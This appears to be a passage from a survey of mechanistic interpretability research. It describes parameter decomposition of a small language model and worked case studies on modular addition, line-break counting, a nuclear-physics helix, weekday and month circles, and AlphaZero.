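*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It split each of the model's 24 weight matrices into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ, which read the activation along v and write the result along u. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is g, multiplying the subcomponent by any number between g and 1 should barely change the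 model's predictions.

The training objective tests many combinations of these reductions, some random and some chosen by an adversarial search to do as much damage as possible. Other terms keep the number of important subcomponents small, discourage subcomponents from being important too often, and make the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

Testing combinations of subcomponents rules out some false explanations. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to an output and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a simpler test, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. Testing combinations also prevents a decomposition from using a separate set of weights for every training example, because the sets for other examples would interfere when the test switched them on.

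The method found 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to opening brackets. Allowing more subcomponents did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries split their components further. Many subcomponents in the attention layers were spread over several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, so the individual head was not the right unit for describing that behaviour.

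Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so the decomposition loses a good deal of what the model learned. The adversarial results are more worrying. When the search had 20 steps to find a harmful combination of reductions that supposedly didn't matter, the KL divergence was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones.

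The sentence "The princess lost her crown" illustrates the difference between a sufficient explanation and a complete one. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. This explanation is short and plausible, and it also works for "The lady lost her crown." But when an adversarial search is allowed to partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005.

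A second search, which required the explanation to withstand such attacks, kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" was still 0.443 under attack. The six subcomponents can produce the answer by themselves, but in the full model others must suppress competing predictions. Braun and colleagues did not work out what all 150 do. They also note that their graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could run the graph in place of the model.

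As a practical test, they edited one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", changing the direction it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general, and fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer on both. They chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them, so this is a favourable case.

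The approach assumes that a network's mechanisms correspond to components that sum to its weights, which may not be true. For example, three features in a two-dimensional space could be represented by unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ that are 120 degrees apart, with a weight matrix that multiplies every vector by 5. A natural description has three mechanisms, 5v₁v₁ᵀ, 5v₂v₂ᵀ and 5v₃v₃ᵀ, each of which multiplies one feature by 5. But their sum multiplies every vector by 7.5. Shrinking each mechanism by a third corrects the sum, but each one alone then multiplies its feature by only 3.33.

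One can reply that the matrix contains a single mechanism. The three directions add up to zero, so v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃). Any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 must also multiply v₁ by 5, so no change to the weights can remove only one feature's processing. Parameter decomposition would treat the matrix as one component, which is reasonable here.

Nonlinear layers are harder to decompose. A neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1) outputs 0.5 when p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, but outputs 0 if either input is set to 0. Its response to p depends on q, so the weights for p and q do not compute separate functions that sum to the output. This difficulty hardly arose in the small networks with known mechanisms. In the model of superposition, for example, each weight belongs to exactly one feature. In some theoretical constructions, many functions share neurons and can still be separated cleanly, but no trained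 network is known to work that way.

The language model results do not settle whether the decomposition is faithful. The subcomponents add up to the original weights, as any division of the weights would if the method also kept the remainder. Faithfulness depends on whether the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, and the longer adversarial searches found many combinations whose removal ruins the predictions. The searches may be exploiting harmless interference that would never build up on its own, a better decomposition may exist, or the model's mechanisms may not be separate parts that sum to its weights.

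## Cases where a decomposition led to a worked-out mechanism

No general method for splitting activations or weights has yet produced a full account of how a language model works. Researchers have got further by taking one task at a time and tracing how a network produces and uses particular components. These cases are a biased sample, because researchers publish a mechanism when they have worked one out, and they pick narrow tasks on which success is likely. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms are then likely to be crisper.

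### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where 7 + 8 gives 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, then became accurate on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed jump known as grokking.

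According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds a and b in three steps:

1. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies w that are multiples of 2π/113.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and add up the results for all frequencies.

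Every wave in the last step reaches its peak of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The first clue came from a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix, which splits it into waves over the 113 numbers. Only six frequencies had any substantial size. These waves could have been a by-product of something else, but the weights that read the MLP gave much stronger evidence. A single matrix describes how the MLP's 512 neurons affect the 113 output scores, and ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

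Nanda and colleagues could then check the activations along the directions used to compute the output. Along the cosine direction for the first frequency, they found 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires coefficients of opposite sign and equal size, and these have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. For each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

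They also replaced parts of the network with the corresponding formulas, or removed them:

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in those neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The first four losses are so small that the differences between them hardly matter. Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the explanation can be checked on all of them. This avoids the problem with the simplified bracket-matching models, which failed on inputs outside the test set.

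Even so, later work changed the account of the second step. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues distinguished two kinds of network. A "clock" network computes the angle of a + b, as described above, while a "pizza" network simply adds the two points on the circle as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalysed the original trained models and found that both kinds add vectors in the first layer. Before its ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron computes

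cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

where φ is the neuron's own phase. Expanding the cosines gives

cos φ · (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ · (sin(wa) + sin(wb))

so all neurons with the same frequency depend on just two numbers, the coordinates of the vector sum. PCA on each such group of neurons agreed. Two components held more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the inputs filled a disc, whereas the clock account predicts a circle.

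In the disc, the vector sum has length 2|cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. That frequency then carries little information about the answer, and the network has to rely on the other frequencies. In a true clock, the length would be constant.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons with products of waves. The fits were good because applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves produces such products. The reanalysis did not change the account of the frequencies or of how the output reads them. It did change the explanation of how the network forms the sum, although the earlier explanation had passed ablation tests on every possible input.

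*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the clock and pizza algorithms more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. In a network that adds modulo 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 respond to roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.9. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the trigonometric analysis to other group operations, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers shown as images.

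### Counting characters in a line

The line-break study concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production language model. Much of the text used to train such models has a fixed maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, the model has to compute the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and determine whether the next word will fit. In the main example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

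Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then used a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers, with a dictionary of 10 million components. Ten of these components responded to particular ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, which suggested that each covered part of a continuous curve.

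The researchers also averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. Reconstructions from the ten sparse components followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each component. But averaging by character count required knowing that the count mattered, which the researchers had learned from the sparse components.

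Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, although some components split further by line width. This similarity eases the worry that an SAE might cut a curve at arbitrary points. The curve's shape is weaker evidence because PCA tends to produce waves from any smooth sequence.

The case for a mechanism rests mainly on the attention heads that read the curve. Newline tokens hold a similar curve for the width of the line. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other before comparing them. In two dimensions, suppose that a count of i lies at the angle iδ on a circle and a width of k lies at kδ. If a head rotates the count by a further εδ, the dot product of query and key is

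cos((k − i − ε)δ)

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline only near the end of a line, whatever the line's width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with both and has no peak. So the extra dimensions have a purpose.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely; one gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates values that a single head can't. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary placed using only averages ranked a real line break above a real non-break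 91% of the time.

The researchers also traced how the model computes the count. Five heads in the first layer produce most of it. Each attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count. The head converts it to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when several outputs are added. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

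Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. In the second intervention, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions. This result is less likely to be a subspace illusion than a successful patch along a trained direction would be, because the researchers knew which heads write the count and which read it.

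The account also led to a prediction that a plot of the curve alone would not have suggested. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend instead to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, where "@@" marks a new starting point. If the account is right, "@@" should disrupt the count in ordinary prose too. Inserting it there did disrupt the count and made the model less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings that the researchers inserted had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the newlines tended to have a larger effect.

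Several steps are still unexplained, such as how the model combines the widths of earlier lines and how it handles words made of several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues add that sparse components can describe a computation correctly but in far too many pieces, a problem they call a "complexity tax". The curve was a simpler description, but they found it by hand for a quantity that is easy to label.

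T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same curve in models with public weights. Models from the GPT-2 family predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, while Gemma-2-9B predicted 78%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-410m is much smaller than the largest GPT-2 model and reached 64%. The better models had smooth, ordered curves, although usually in later layers than in Claude. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve completed one turn in about 155 positions, close to the 150-character lines in the data. This agreement is little evidence of a shared mechanism, because PCA waves typically match the length of the sampled range whether or not the network uses a cycle. T-Tech calls its probe results correlational and did not look for the heads that rotate the curve.

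### A helix for atomic nuclei

Kitouni and colleagues trained a network on 3,363 atomic nuclei. It takes the numbers of protons and neutrons and predicts properties such as the binding energy, the energy needed to break the nucleus apart. Each number has its own learned vector, and nothing in the input format indicates that 50 and 51 are neighbours. Yet the vectors lie in numerical order along a helix when projected onto their first three principal components.

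To test whether these components were meaningful, the researchers first kept only the leading ones at a given layer, set the others to zero, and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. As with any such substitution, this is evidence that the subspace spanned by the components matters to the network, but it doesn't show that the individual axes are meaningful.

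Second, they considered whether the helix was a phantom oscillation, an artifact of applying PCA to smooth data. The network's components had structure that phantom oscillations lack, including a clear split between even and odd numbers of protons. Smoothness can't explain a component that alternates with every step, so the split is probably real. The helix itself is smooth, so this argument is weaker evidence that the helix is real. A stricter test would compare it with equally smooth surrogate data. However, the network had to learn its smoothness, unlike a random walk, which is smooth by construction.

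The researchers then drew a hypothesis about what the components do from a standard physics formula, which approximates the binding energy as a sum of terms. One term grows with the total number of particles, another depends on (N − Z)², where N and Z are the numbers of neutrons and protons, and a third depends on whether N and Z are even or odd. The researchers fitted a helix to the vectors, changed its shape, and put the altered vectors back into the network. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount, as a change to the first term would. Widening it sharpened the arcs in the predictions, much as a larger (N − Z)² term would. Doubling its frequency doubled the number of arcs.

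The clearest of these results come from a network trained on the output of the formula, whose terms the researchers already knew. They hold for only part of the range, and no account of the weights explains how the network turns a position on the helix into an energy. The paper's conclusion refers to a full description of the network's algorithms, but the evidence better supports the statement in its appendix that "the full picture is not completely clear yet".

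The helix appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy, and it isn't necessary for the task. When Kitouni and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the helix disappeared, but the vectors still formed a continuous curve and accuracy was roughly the same. They suggest that weight decay favours a curve that winds around zero because such a curve keeps the vectors short while leaving enough distance between them.

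They also compared principal components of the last hidden layer with known terms from physics. One resembled the term for total size, another the even-odd term, and a third the staircase pattern of the nuclear shell model, which the standard formula lacks. The output is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so each component contributes to it separately. However, the researchers chose the matches by cosine similarity. The staircase match is much more specific than the match to total size, because a component that rises steadily with size would resemble many physical quantities.

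### Circles of weekdays and months

Some small networks add numbers by representing them on circles, which gave researchers a reason to look for circles in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE components that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and those from another group formed a circle with the months in order.

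They argue that such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature. By their definition, a feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. On a measure of irreducibility, the groups for days, years and months in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. They did not know why they had found so few others they could interpret.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The paper then replaces the activation for the starting day with an artificial one that has a new day's position on the circle and average values in every other dimension. In early layers, this changed the answer almost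 as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt with the new day, and usually more than copying the top five principal components. When the activation was moved to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle.

The circle therefore carries information about the day that later layers use. Engels and colleagues made the stronger claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Their GPT-2 results are a reason for caution, because GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

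In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, gets the answer by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The model combines its inputs in layer 18, at the last token of the question, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

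The strongest evidence comes from patching between tasks. Copying the activations in the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tends to make the model answer "February", and copying from the month question into an addition problem tends to produce 14. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but patching them into addition problems gave different numbers. When the model gave the wrong month, patching still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

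The model does use circles for this addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These neurons fall into groups, each with a single period. Directions fitted only on addition problems also changed the answers to questions about days, months and hours. The researchers had to amplify these directions tenfold, which suggests that the model also has other information about the sum.

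These results don't contradict the patching by Engels and colleagues, who worked with different models. A patch to the starting day should change the answer whether the model rotates a circle or converts the day to a number and adds. Patching therefore could not distinguish the two mechanisms, and neither could amplifying the weekday neuron groups that semi-NMF found.

It is also doubtful that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as it would if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by about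 as much.

Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of this step pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words, so it is weaker evidence than the test with hours. Weekdays are also naturally discrete, and a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

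### AlphaZero

Work applying NMF to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, got much less far toward a mechanism. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) factorized the activations at each layer. A component's coefficients can be shown as a heat map over the 64 squares, and a person who knows chess can look for what the highlighted squares have in common. Some components seemed to relate to the choice of the next move. The method is appealing because it doesn't start from a list of human concepts, so it could in principle find something that chess players have no name for.

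"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" describes its NMF analysis as preliminary. Its main analysis trains probes to predict known concepts, such as king safety, from the activations, and the paper states that probing measures correlation, not causation. The NMF analysis has the same limitation. A component that activates on the squares a piece could move to may help AlphaZero choose a move, or it may only reflect that the move is available. "Understanding RL Vision" addressed a similar doubt about a CoinRun network by removing the buzzsaw component and counting collisions. The equivalent test for AlphaZero would be to remove a component and check whether the network stops favouring the moves that component highlights.
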